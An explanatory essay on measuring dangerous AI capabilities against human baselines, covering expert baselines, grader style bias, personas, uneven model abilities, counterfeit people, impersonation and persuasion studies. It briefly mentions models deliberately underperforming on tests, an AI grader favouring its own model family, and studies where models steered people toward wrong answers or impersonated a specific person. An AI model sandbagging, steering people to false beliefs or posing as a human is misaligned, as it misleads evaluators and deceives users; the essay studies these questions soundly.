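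Reed and colleagues describe a score below that of human experts as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. To show that a model is clearly worse than experts, a tester has to compare its score with the lower end of the interval around the experts' average. The experts averaged 40%, but their true average could be as low as 29%, so the model would have to score below 29%, and a score of 35% would not be enough.

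The choice of statistic can also decide the result. *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. In this example, that would raise the baseline from 40% to about 48.5%, and the model would drop from eight points ahead to just behind. The best attempt is a reasonable standard for testing whether models can match very good work, but it's a poor estimate of what a typical expert does.

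### What GPQA's experts established

GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, pairs an expert baseline with a non-expert one. David Rein and colleagues built it in 2023 by having specialists write the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted access to the web. The non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, not far above the 25% that guessing would produce.

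The experts' success suggests that specialists can work out the answers to most of the questions. If both groups had scored 34%, the questions might just have been bad. The non-experts' failure suggests that a clever person can't simply look the answers up.

When an expert disagrees with the answer key, either could be wrong. Rein and colleagues read the experts' responses and found that in 25% of the disagreements the expert acknowledged making a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). So at most about 26% of the questions were faulty, assuming the experts who agreed with the key did so for the right reasons. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* misdescribes the 74%, which is an estimate of the share of sound questions, as the experts' accuracy after discounting flawed questions.

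Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts generally got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% as the score of PhD experts on this subset, but that figure comes from the wider set. Neither the original experts nor the non-experts can provide a baseline for Diamond, because their answers were used to select its questions. The experts would score close to 100%, and the non-experts' score would be misleadingly low.

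In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions. According to HumanProgress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, they scored just under 70%, even though the questions had been chosen because earlier experts got them right, while o1 scored 78%. The eight-point gap is nearly three times the standard error of o1's score, though the experts' average has its own uncertainty. The result also depends on the set-up. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists o1 at 73.2%, about three points above the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI warned in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that its result did not mean o1 was more capable than somebody with a PhD.

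The dispute about o1 no longer matters much for today's models. The best model scored 39% when GPQA was new, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) estimates that models took roughly a year to pass the experts. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra first on Diamond with 96.3%, missing about seven of the 198 questions. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation. The top two models on Vals AI's final leaderboard were a quarter of a percentage point apart, which is equivalent to half a question.

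### What developers should disclose

The mix-up over the 65% shows why a human score needs a description of how testers obtained it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for the model reports in which developers publish their safety tests. A report can get partial or full credit on each, and five of them concern the comparison with people:

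| Subject | Needed for partial credit | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | how many there were, and their qualifications | how the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their results | a summary such as the average score | the uncertainty, the reason for the chosen statistic, and any difference from the model's test |
| Their conditions | the time allowed and the resources available, such as the internet | how the testers motivated them, how long a typical question took, and any problems |
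| No human baseline: the reason | why a comparison is unsuitable or impractical | supporting details, such as the likely cost |
| No human baseline: the alternative | another way to interpret the score | why it is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The model report has to include the information about participants, even if somebody else ran the human test and published the details. Otherwise a reader has to piece the comparison together from several documents, as Reed and colleagues did for Gemini.

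McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, and that a well-reported test may still be a bad one. For example, a report can get full marks even if its baseline came from three tired graduate students, as long as it discloses this.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM criteria to three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

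### Are expert baselines worth the trouble?

Expert baselines are expensive. Rein and colleagues spent about $120,000 on GPQA, not counting Rein's own salary, and paid their experts almost $100 an hour on average. Adding experts to make a baseline more precise can cost much less. At that hourly rate, going from ten experts to 30 on a five-hour test would cost about $10,000 more, which a company that trains frontier models can easily afford. Finding 20 more people who know the subject may be harder. In a narrow field there may not be many more, and a tester then has to accept a wide confidence interval and report it.

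*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which has AI agents build financial spreadsheets, rejects a human baseline for a different reason. A human pass rate would depend on the participants' experience, their time limit and whether anyone reviewed their work, and none of these is standardized. The benchmark instead bases its pass mark on what the work requires, and uses reference solutions to show that the tasks can be done correctly. This is a good reason not to use a human pass rate as the pass mark, since a spreadsheet with a serious error is unacceptable even if many professionals would make the same error, but it's a weaker reason to have no human scores at all. Reference solutions don't show how often a competent professional would get a task right, and testers can report the time limit they choose.

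Experts also answer many questions outside their speciality. The eight chemists who answered 600 questions for *ChemExplain* averaged 73.3%, but one of them scored 94.1% on questions in his own field. A model that scored 80% would beat the average chemist but do much worse than this specialist in his field. *SciPredict* matched each person's expertise to the topics of the questions. This sets a higher standard, because the model is compared with a different specialist in every field. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first tests whether a model beats the average expert across a whole subject, and the second tests whether it beats specialists in their own fields.

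Pooling the experts' answers can also raise the standard. On 94.0% of those 600 questions, at least five of the eight chemists chose the answer in the key. When two or three were wrong, they usually picked different wrong answers, so their mistakes mostly came from gaps in individual knowledge, not a shared misunderstanding.

A newer worry is that experts will secretly ask an AI for answers. In the example of the ten experts, suppose three of them copy from a stronger model that scores 90%. The experts' average rises from 40% to 55%, and the model at 48% now appears to be well behind. *ABC-Bench* banned AI assistance and checked for it in two ways. The freelancing platform Upwork took screenshots while people worked, and the testers compared submissions with AI-written answers. Neither method would reliably catch somebody who reworded an answer from their phone. Supervising the test in person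 would be safer, but fewer specialists would be willing to take part.

Baselines also go out of date, though more slowly than comparisons with other models. Experts acquire better tools and methods, and the answers to old questions may become common knowledge. An old score can also be impossible to interpret because nobody recorded the conditions. Kang and colleagues compared their best human scores with published ones for three benchmarks. The published score was within two points of theirs on Winoground, but 13 points higher on MMVP and 38 points higher on V\*. These comparisons are approximate because the formats and question sets differed. If the original conditions were fully recorded, a tester could repeat the test on a few new people to see whether the old score still holds.

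Models often get many attempts at a problem while people get one. On the 2024 exams of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, OpenAI's o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. OpenAI noted that a score of 93% would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, but those students had each submitted one answer per problem.

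Repeated testing raises a model's score only if the best result is picked. The *ABC-Bench* team ran each model ten times on each task and averaged the results, which makes the score more precise without raising it. For dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the maximum, because one harmful answer may be enough to cause harm. A malicious user can also ask as often as they like, although they may not be able to tell which answer is right.

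A small baseline is much better than none if the people are suitable and the conditions fair. Comparison with the ten experts in the example can't show whether a model at 48% is better than they are, but it leaves little doubt about a model at 90% or 10%. Developers who compare a model only with earlier models can miss a dangerous level of ability, because each new model may look like a modest advance on the last. Before Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, Google DeepMind's results showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not that it was already about as good as human experts.

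A large baseline with a serious bias can do more harm because it looks precise. Suppose a hundred experts who could average 40% rush through the test and average 30%. With the same standard deviation as before, the interval is only three points either way. A model at 38% would then appear clearly better than the experts, who would have beaten it with a little more time.

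## Does human-likeness distort measures of dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or a system exercised it without control. Human-likeness distorts a measure of such an ability if it changes the score, or what people infer from the score, without changing how much harm the model could cause. Suppose two models would give an attacker the same help, but one writes like a consultant and the other like a tired student. If graders give them 70 and 55 out of 100, human-likeness is a confound, and the 15-point gap doesn't measure a difference in danger.

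Human-likeness isn't a confound when it makes a model more dangerous. A model used for fraud has to pass for a person, so a test of fraud capability should reward it for doing so. The consultant's answer might also be more dangerous than the student's if a novice could follow only the consultant's.

Human-likeness could distort the results of a chemistry or hacking test in three ways. Graders may respond to the style of an answer. A model imitating a person may perform below its ability. Testers may also assume, as they would of a person, that a model that fails an easy task can't do a harder one.

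### Grading the style

Testers often use another language model to grade a model's written answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased grader would call every pair a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of pairs in which the grader chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the grader always chose markdown. Another set of pairs tested for length bias in the same way, with one answer padded to nearly three times the length of the other.

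| AI grader | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might simply be easier to read, so Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI graders, all except GPT-4o, chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgments, people's true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, but even 70% is below the lowest rate among those four graders. All five graders date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

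People rarely type headings and bullet points in conversation, so these graders rewarded a style that looks machine-written. If a dangerous model wrote the way people chat, graders like these would probably give it a lower score.

A grader's preference between two equally good answers does little damage if it disappears when one of them is better. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested whether it disappears, using 600 research ideas from published papers. They had a language model rewrite each idea in several styles, such as wordier, grander or more confident, and made weak versions by removing supporting detail or adding errors of logic. On average, four general-purpose AI graders scored a sound idea in plain words above a weak one in impressive language only 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so the graders didn't necessarily prefer the weak idea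 in all of the other 45%.

Individual graders differed widely from that average. When they had no background reading, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the sound idea 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 1%. Asking graders to watch out for style didn't help, as style changed their scores by about 0.57 points on average without the warning and 0.58 with it. A grader that isn't swayed by style can still be bad at judging ideas. In one setting, a model trained to review papers hardly reacted to style but never scored a sound idea above a weak one, apparently because it gave nearly everything the same mark.

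Ji and colleagues had two people check a sample of the rewrites, and about 93% kept the scientific substance. The figure was 87.5% for the most heavily hyped version, so changes in content may explain a little of the effect.

Style affects human graders too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture. Some explanations contained planted errors, and the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. With hedged wording, 50.4% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording, although readers trusted the confident explanations no more than the neutral ones. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

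Confident wording made the most difference when the planted error was an omission, meaning a missing step in the argument. Omissions were also the hardest errors to notice. Readers reported an error in 39% of explanations with an omission, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction. A laboratory procedure with a missing step can read well and still fail, so a grader who misses the gap will overrate the danger. Park and colleagues' readers were online workers, though, and specialists marking work in their own field would presumably catch more errors.

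Graders may also react to the idea of a machine author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 write rival versions of thirty passages from a book in which Raymond Queneau retells one story in many styles. Judges chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the author labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. Thirteen AI judges shifted more, from 29.8% to 64.1%. The passages were the same under both sets of labels, so only the supposed author can explain the change.

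A human-like style could therefore raise a score by hiding that a machine wrote the text, or lower it by looking less polished. Literary judgments are unusually open to suggestion, more so than a chemist's check of a quantity. None of these experiments used dangerous material. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested whether labels change AI graders' marks for identical texts. Its author avoided any reference to crime to reduce the risk of an account ban, and notes that a sensitive topic might itself raise or lower the marks.

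### An AI grader and three experts

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI grader with experts on dangerous material. They tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to draw out harmful help, and how useful its answers would be to someone planning harm. GPT-4o-mini graded resistance and harmfulness on 100-point scales. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without seeing which model had written them or how GPT-4o-mini had scored them.

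| Quantity | Experts' average | AI grader's average | Gap | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance (higher is safer) | 58.7 | 82.5 | +23.8 | 0.78 |
| Harmfulness of answers (higher is more dangerous) | 42.0 | 60.4 | +18.4 | 0.63 |

The AI grader gave higher scores than the experts on both scales, which made the models' resistance look better and their answers look worse. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores only to rank models.

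The gap between the AI grader's scores and the experts' doesn't show that fluent writing impressed the grader and not the experts, because Jin and colleagues never varied the style. GPT-4o-mini may give high scores more readily, or lack the chemistry knowledge to notice what is wrong with an answer. The experts' average scores for the same 50 answers ranged from 36.3 to 46.1, so even two specialists reading identical text can differ by almost ten points.

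The AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, seems to favour models from its own family. It scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher on average than five graders from other companies did, while for other models the difference was only 1.4 to 2.6 points. An equal increase for every model would not affect comparisons between them, but an extra five or six points for GPT models could easily change the ranking, because all twelve models fell within 8.6 points of one another on harmfulness. GPT-4o-mini may give higher scores to a style like its own, but the GPT answers may also have contained more of what it counts as harmful.

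Testers could measure how style affects scores by rewriting the same 50 answers in a plain, a confident and a casual style. Experts would first confirm that the useful content hadn't changed. The AI grader and a new group of experts would then mark the versions, with no expert seeing the same answer twice. If the change in score had a standard deviation of about 10 points across answers, the average change would have a standard error of 10 / √50, or 1.4 points. Testers would then have an 80% chance of detecting a style effect of four points.

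Even if style clearly affects the marks, the grader may not be making a mistake. Testers could check by giving novices instructions for a harmless task of similar difficulty, written in each style. If the novices succeed more often with the polished version, its higher marks are justified.

Human work and machine work can also differ in more than style. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics exam questions, and 224 answers to the same questions by language models told to write as students. Experts marked all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from the experts' by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the models' answers. Three other AI graders also did worse on the students' work. A second human marker was never two points out on a sample of 50, so the marking scheme doesn't explain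 the AI graders' errors. Changing the surface style of the answers didn't close the gap.

This could matter when one AI grader marks both a model and the experts in its baseline. In many of its worst errors, Gemini gave students credit they hadn't earned. If AI graders were as lenient with human experts as Gemini was with students, the baseline would be too high and a dangerous model would look safer by comparison. School mathematics is very different from virology, but testers could check for this leniency by having people mark a sample of answers from both the model and the experts.

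### What a persona hides

A persona can lower a model's accuracy even when the character is an expert, unlike the ignorant 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's games.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of persona prompts on six language models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least. On MT-Bench, which marks written answers out of ten, expert personas lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. The paper's proposed explanation is that extra instructions interfere with recalling facts that models memorised during their initial training on text. The size of the effect depended on the model, the task and where the persona appeared in the prompt.

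These small losses would matter mainly for a model close to a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Telling a model to play an ignorant persona could hide much more capability, but Jones and Bergen didn't test how much chemistry knowledge remained under their 19-year-old persona.

Developers can also train a manner, such as warmth, into a model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training also made models more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user), and that errors increased most when users stated their own beliefs. A trained manner is harder for testers to remove than a persona prompt, because they would need a version of the model from before that training, which outside testers may not get.

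A model may also underperform deliberately, and then its score is too low whatever character it is playing.

To isolate a persona's effect, testers should ask the same model the same questions with and without it. A third run, with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the persona, would show whether any long prompt harms the answers as much. *Principled Personas* (2025) describes a wider comparison, with 27 tasks in factual knowledge and reasoning and personas ranging from an expert in history to an expert in Minoan civilization. For a test of dangerous capability, the important personas are ordinary people, because those are the ones that help a model pass as human.

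Comparing the answers question by question makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a model gets 140 of 200 questions right without a persona and 124 with one, a drop from 70% to 62%. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the eight-point drop could be chance. But suppose the persona turned 26 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. If the persona had no effect, those 36 changes should split about evenly. The difference of 16 has a standard error of √36, or 6, so it is about 2.7 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be chance.

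The lower score is a reasonable measure of the product if customers can use the model only with the persona and can't prompt the model to drop it. But the same company may sell the underlying model to other developers without a persona, and the lower score doesn't apply to that model. Evaluators should therefore state which of the two they tested for dangerous capability.

### Abilities that don't fit together

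In people, skill at one mental task usually predicts skill at others, and hardly anyone can do the hard parts of a subject without the easy ones. An employer hiring a chemistry graduate therefore doesn't check whether they can add. Human exams also depend on this, because a few dozen questions are used to judge how well someone would do everything else they might have to do.

Suppose skill at laboratory arithmetic and skill at planning experiments have a correlation of 0.7 among people. Someone who is one standard deviation below average at arithmetic has only about a 16% chance of being above average at planning. If the two skills were uncorrelated among models, a model with a similarly low arithmetic score would have a 50% chance, and the arithmetic test could not be used to predict planning skill.

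AI systems can also solve problems that people find hard while failing at ones people find easier. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions machines that easily solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add seven ones together. Newer leading models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, yet none of the four AI graders that Mao and colleagues tested gave exactly the expert's mark more than 38% of the time, compared with 82% for a second human marker. A person who could solve every problem would usually mark better than that. A tester who used ARC-AGI-3's games in March 2026 to decide which models needed a serious examination would have dismissed all of them, although models could already nearly match professionals at office work.

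Firestone suggests borrowing from psychologists, who have long had to work out what babies and animals know when their behaviour doesn't show it. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about gravity. When they drop a favourite toy, it may just be because they have poor control of their hands. In other cases, the lack of ability is real. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one with human signers and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

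*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines anthropocentric bias as judging a model by human standards without a good reason for using them. One form is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something else about the test may have caused it. For example, one study found that people beat language models at following deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

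The results in *FUSE* may contain a failure of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 84.7% of the biology questions correctly, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 answered 78.4%, even though it did better in chemistry. Opus 4.8 may know less biology. But the study counted empty replies as wrong, and in another part of the study 78.6% of Opus 4.8's turns came back empty, apparently because a filter removed them. Such a filter makes a product safer while it works, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge.

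The other form of the bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is dismissing a model's success because the model reached it in an unfamiliar way. Their example is a model that adds correctly by a general method that people don't use. Such a model can still add, and the same reasoning applies to danger tests, because instructions that work are dangerous however the model arrived at them.

Testers can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A tester should check how many mistakes a competent human planner makes before calling a model harmless because its plan contains mistakes.

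Judging models by human patterns of ability can also exaggerate danger. A person who scores well on a virology exam has probably spent years in laboratories and picked up skills the exam doesn't test. A model may have learned the answers from text and have none of those skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that neither passing nor failing one test settles whether a capacity is present.

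To test this directly, testers would give several models both the easy task and the hard one, even if a model fails the easy one. If any model passes only the hard task, testers can't use the easy one to rule out danger. They should then repeat the failed tasks under different conditions, for instance by giving the model examples, tools or more time to reason, to see which failures remain.

### The expert's route to harm

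Tests written by experts have the same problem as the imitation game. An expert designing a danger test naturally thinks of the steps an expert would take and turns each one into a task. If a model fails several of them, the expert may conclude that it can't reach the goal. But the model may not need those steps. It might try thousands of possibilities where a specialist would rely on judgment, use software for the parts it does badly, or advise a person who does the practical work.

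Firestone describes a vision experiment that shows how this can go wrong. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses suddenly if the piece shrinks past a certain point. Researchers chose pieces through experiments on people, then tested image-recognition networks on the same pieces. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that people and networks recognise things in fundamentally different ways. When other researchers chose pieces through experiments on the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too. The original test had measured how well networks recognise things from the clues that people use.

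Jin and colleagues state that their test measures how much a model helps someone with general scientific knowledge who asks it questions and reads the answers. The test does not cover models working independently for long periods, several models cooperating, or anything done in the physical world. A model with a low score could still be dangerous in one of those ways.

Tasks that specify only the result reduce this problem. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the goal can be to retrieve a file from a practice network by any method the model finds. Testers can still mark the expert's steps to help explain a failure, but missing one shouldn't count as proof that the model is incapable. This works less well in biology, where testers can't safely let a model pursue the real result and have to choose a harmless substitute. That choice brings back some of the expert's assumptions.

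### Failing the imitation game

The imitation game is even less suitable for showing that a model is safe. A model fails when judges notice something about it that isn't human, which could be ignorance, but it could also be that the model is too polite, too tidy or too good at chemistry. Failure would be reassuring only if dangerous models were more likely to pass than harmless ones. There is little reason to expect that, except in fraud and similar crimes, because a poisoner can use advice that plainly comes from a machine.

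Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability in chemistry. Models with that ability fail the imitation game 90% of the time, because they sound like eager assistants, and models without it fail 80% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

The regulator should be slightly more worried than before. The numbers are invented, but Jones and Bergen's results show that failing to pass as human can be weak evidence of safety. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, so a regulator who took failure as a sign of safety would have cleared both. That would be correct for ELIZA, which has no knowledge of chemistry, but not necessarily for GPT-4o.

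### Could human tests work for models anyway?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the structure of human abilities along with the facts. If so, human tests would work fairly well for them, and worries about uneven abilities would be exaggerated. Millière and Rathkopf, who consider a version of this argument, agree that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the ones we know. But they think that whether a model has a given ability is an empirical question, and that the ability shouldn't have to resemble the human version to count.

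There is some evidence that AI models and people find similar things difficult. Park and colleagues asked six AI models to find the same planted errors as their human readers. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions, so omissions were hardest for them too. Some differences between people and machines also shrink when both do the task under the same conditions. Image-recognition networks used to label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same kind of choice, people tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict.

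Other differences remain. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone found nothing unfair in the test that would explain this failure. Those networks are old and learned from pictures, so the students' exam answers are better evidence about language models, and they count against the argument. Mao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes fell into a few predictable patterns, while the students' were much more varied, even though the models had learned from human writing and had been told to write like students.

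Whether a test transfers from people to models probably depends on what it measures, and testers can check. Only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions in *FUSE* concern specific hazards. Most of the rest cover ordinary science, on the reasonable assumption that anyone who knows the basics is closer to knowing the dangerous parts. Jin and colleagues ranked the twelve models on the 304 questions alone and on all the questions, and the rank correlation was 0.93. With only twelve models, the true figure could be as low as about 0.76, which would still be strong. General science knowledge was therefore a good guide to which models knew more about hazards, as it probably would be among people.

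This is the most favourable kind of case for transfer, because facts about hazards and facts about ordinary science both come from text. It doesn't show that a model's knowledge predicts what it can do in days of independent work with tools. When a model succeeds at a realistic version of the task itself, that success is enough evidence, so a human test doesn't need to transfer. The assumption that models are like people matters most when a model fails and a tester wants to call it safe, which is also where the evidence for the assumption is weakest.

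## When is passing as human itself the danger?

Harms other than fraud can also depend on people mistaking a machine for a person. In a covert influence campaign, each automated account has to look like a different citizen. A machine posing as a companion, such as a widower on a dating site, may have to keep up the pretence for weeks.

Three easily confused abilities are behind these harms, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. A model can convince strangers that it is human, which is what Turing's game tests. It can convince people that it is a particular person they know. It can also change what people believe or do.

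### Counterfeit people

In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass as human "counterfeit people" and proposed a legal ban on creating them or "passing along" ones that others had made. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the essay at length.

Dennett thought counterfeit people would do enormous damage to human trust, even if we learned reliable ways to expose them. Counterfeit money similarly harms even people who never handle a forged note, because everyone has to start checking. He also warned that whoever controls the AI systems could exploit our fears and talk us into "policies and convictions that will make us vulnerable to still more manipulation". He added that the systems can reproduce, unlike nuclear bombs, so we might lose control of them.

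Dennett wanted AI to carry a watermark similar to the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes against copying. He also wanted devices that warn their users when they detect the watermark, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables it. Three years later, Marcus renewed the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*.

Some philosophers who commented on the essay thought Dennett was badly placed to make this argument. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them. They asked what makes a chatbot a counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as a person. Others answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. He could accept that a sophisticated AI really has beliefs and still want to stop it posing as a human. That answer seems right,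 since the ban concerns a false claim about who is speaking.

The legal difficulty is more serious. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether tort law, which compensates people for injuries, should cover a general loss of trust when there is no "single, concrete harm". A duty to disclose avoids this problem because a regulator only has to show that the notice was missing. It would also still allow imitations made openly for fun or research. The European Union has taken this approach in Article 50 of its AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

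The philosopher John Danaher suggests in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* (Philosophical Disquisitions) that the alarm may partly reflect an educated elite's fear of losing its advantage. That may explain why some people find Dennett's argument appealing, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The comparison with counterfeit money fits the argument about trust much better than the argument about manipulation. A forged note is worthless once it is marked as a forgery, but a machine-written argument may still convince people who know that a machine wrote it. If so, a perfect watermark could protect trust without preventing most of the manipulation.

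### Passing for one particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) changes Turing's game to test whether a machine can pass for a specific individual. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge has up to ten minutes to chat with two hidden players and decide which is the target, somebody the judge knows, and which is an impersonator. The players have to discuss an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, because a question about last year's birthday present could end the game at once.

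Ten groups of three people who knew each other well first played among themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI to impersonate the study's lead author, using ten years of his messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for more than six years on average, played against it without being told that an AI was involved.

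| Players | Rounds | Judges' choices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target and a human impersonator | 30 | the target in 17 (57%) | 39% to 73% |
| The AI and a friend, both imitating the author | 10 | the AI in 7 (70%) | 40% to 89% |
| The author and the AI | 20 | the AI in 7 (35%) | 18% to 57% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the judges could have been guessing. The AI may imitate the author better than his friends do and still be less convincing than he is, but there were too few rounds to establish either. If the AI's true success rate against the author is 35%, it would take about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%. The author also had to play two games at once against the AI, which may have made him act less like himself.

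When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the twenty friends said they had suspected it. Thirteen had rejected the AI when it played against the author, so at least seven decided that it wasn't their friend without suspecting that it was a machine. They presumably thought it was somebody else impersonating him.

Judges mostly spotted the AI because it overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It also made little use of shared history. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI was given the same exchange but didn't use it.

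The choice of judges matters even more here than in Turing's game. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another test, based on a volunteer's private messages, in which current methods failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. It is therefore much easier for a machine to pose as a bank manager the customer has never met than as the customer's daughter. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite research on "digital twins", models built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers to new questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real person's, which suggests that a model can resemble people in general while imitating a particular person poorly.

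The game doesn't closely resemble a real fraud. Its rule against personal questions helps the machine, because a suspicious relative would be free to ask them. But the judges know that one player is an impostor, while in ordinary life people tend to believe others are who they claim to be. Wellyanto and colleagues think this second difference would make an impersonator more successful outside the laboratory, and they warn of phishing and identity theft.

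### Persuading better than people do

An AI that passes as human may help a swindler or a campaigner get people to listen, but the harm usually comes from what those people then believe or do. A test of how much the AI changes people's beliefs and actions measures performance, and the natural comparison is with skilled human persuaders.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had these details and the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This means the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher (95% interval 26% to 161%). The study can't show that the personal details caused this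 lead, although the original article credited them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report in *Author Correction* that a calculation error had made the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details look significant, though GPT-4's lead over people still stands.

People can change their minds in a debate without losing money. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in a quiz with money at stake. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took the quiz and earned money for right answers, while 354 earned money for steering a quiz taker towards an answer the researchers had chosen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer other quiz takers in the same way. People followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and a human's 59.9% of the time. When the chosen answer was wrong, they followed Claude's advice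 45.7% of the time and a human's 35.4%.

Quiz takers on their own got 70% right. Human persuaders cut this to 62% when they argued for wrong answers, and Claude cut it to 55%. Claude's advantage shrank by about one percentage point with each question, and people trusted it less after seeing through a false argument. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a significant advantage over people only when it argued for wrong answers. That result is weaker because the human comparison came from the earlier experiment.

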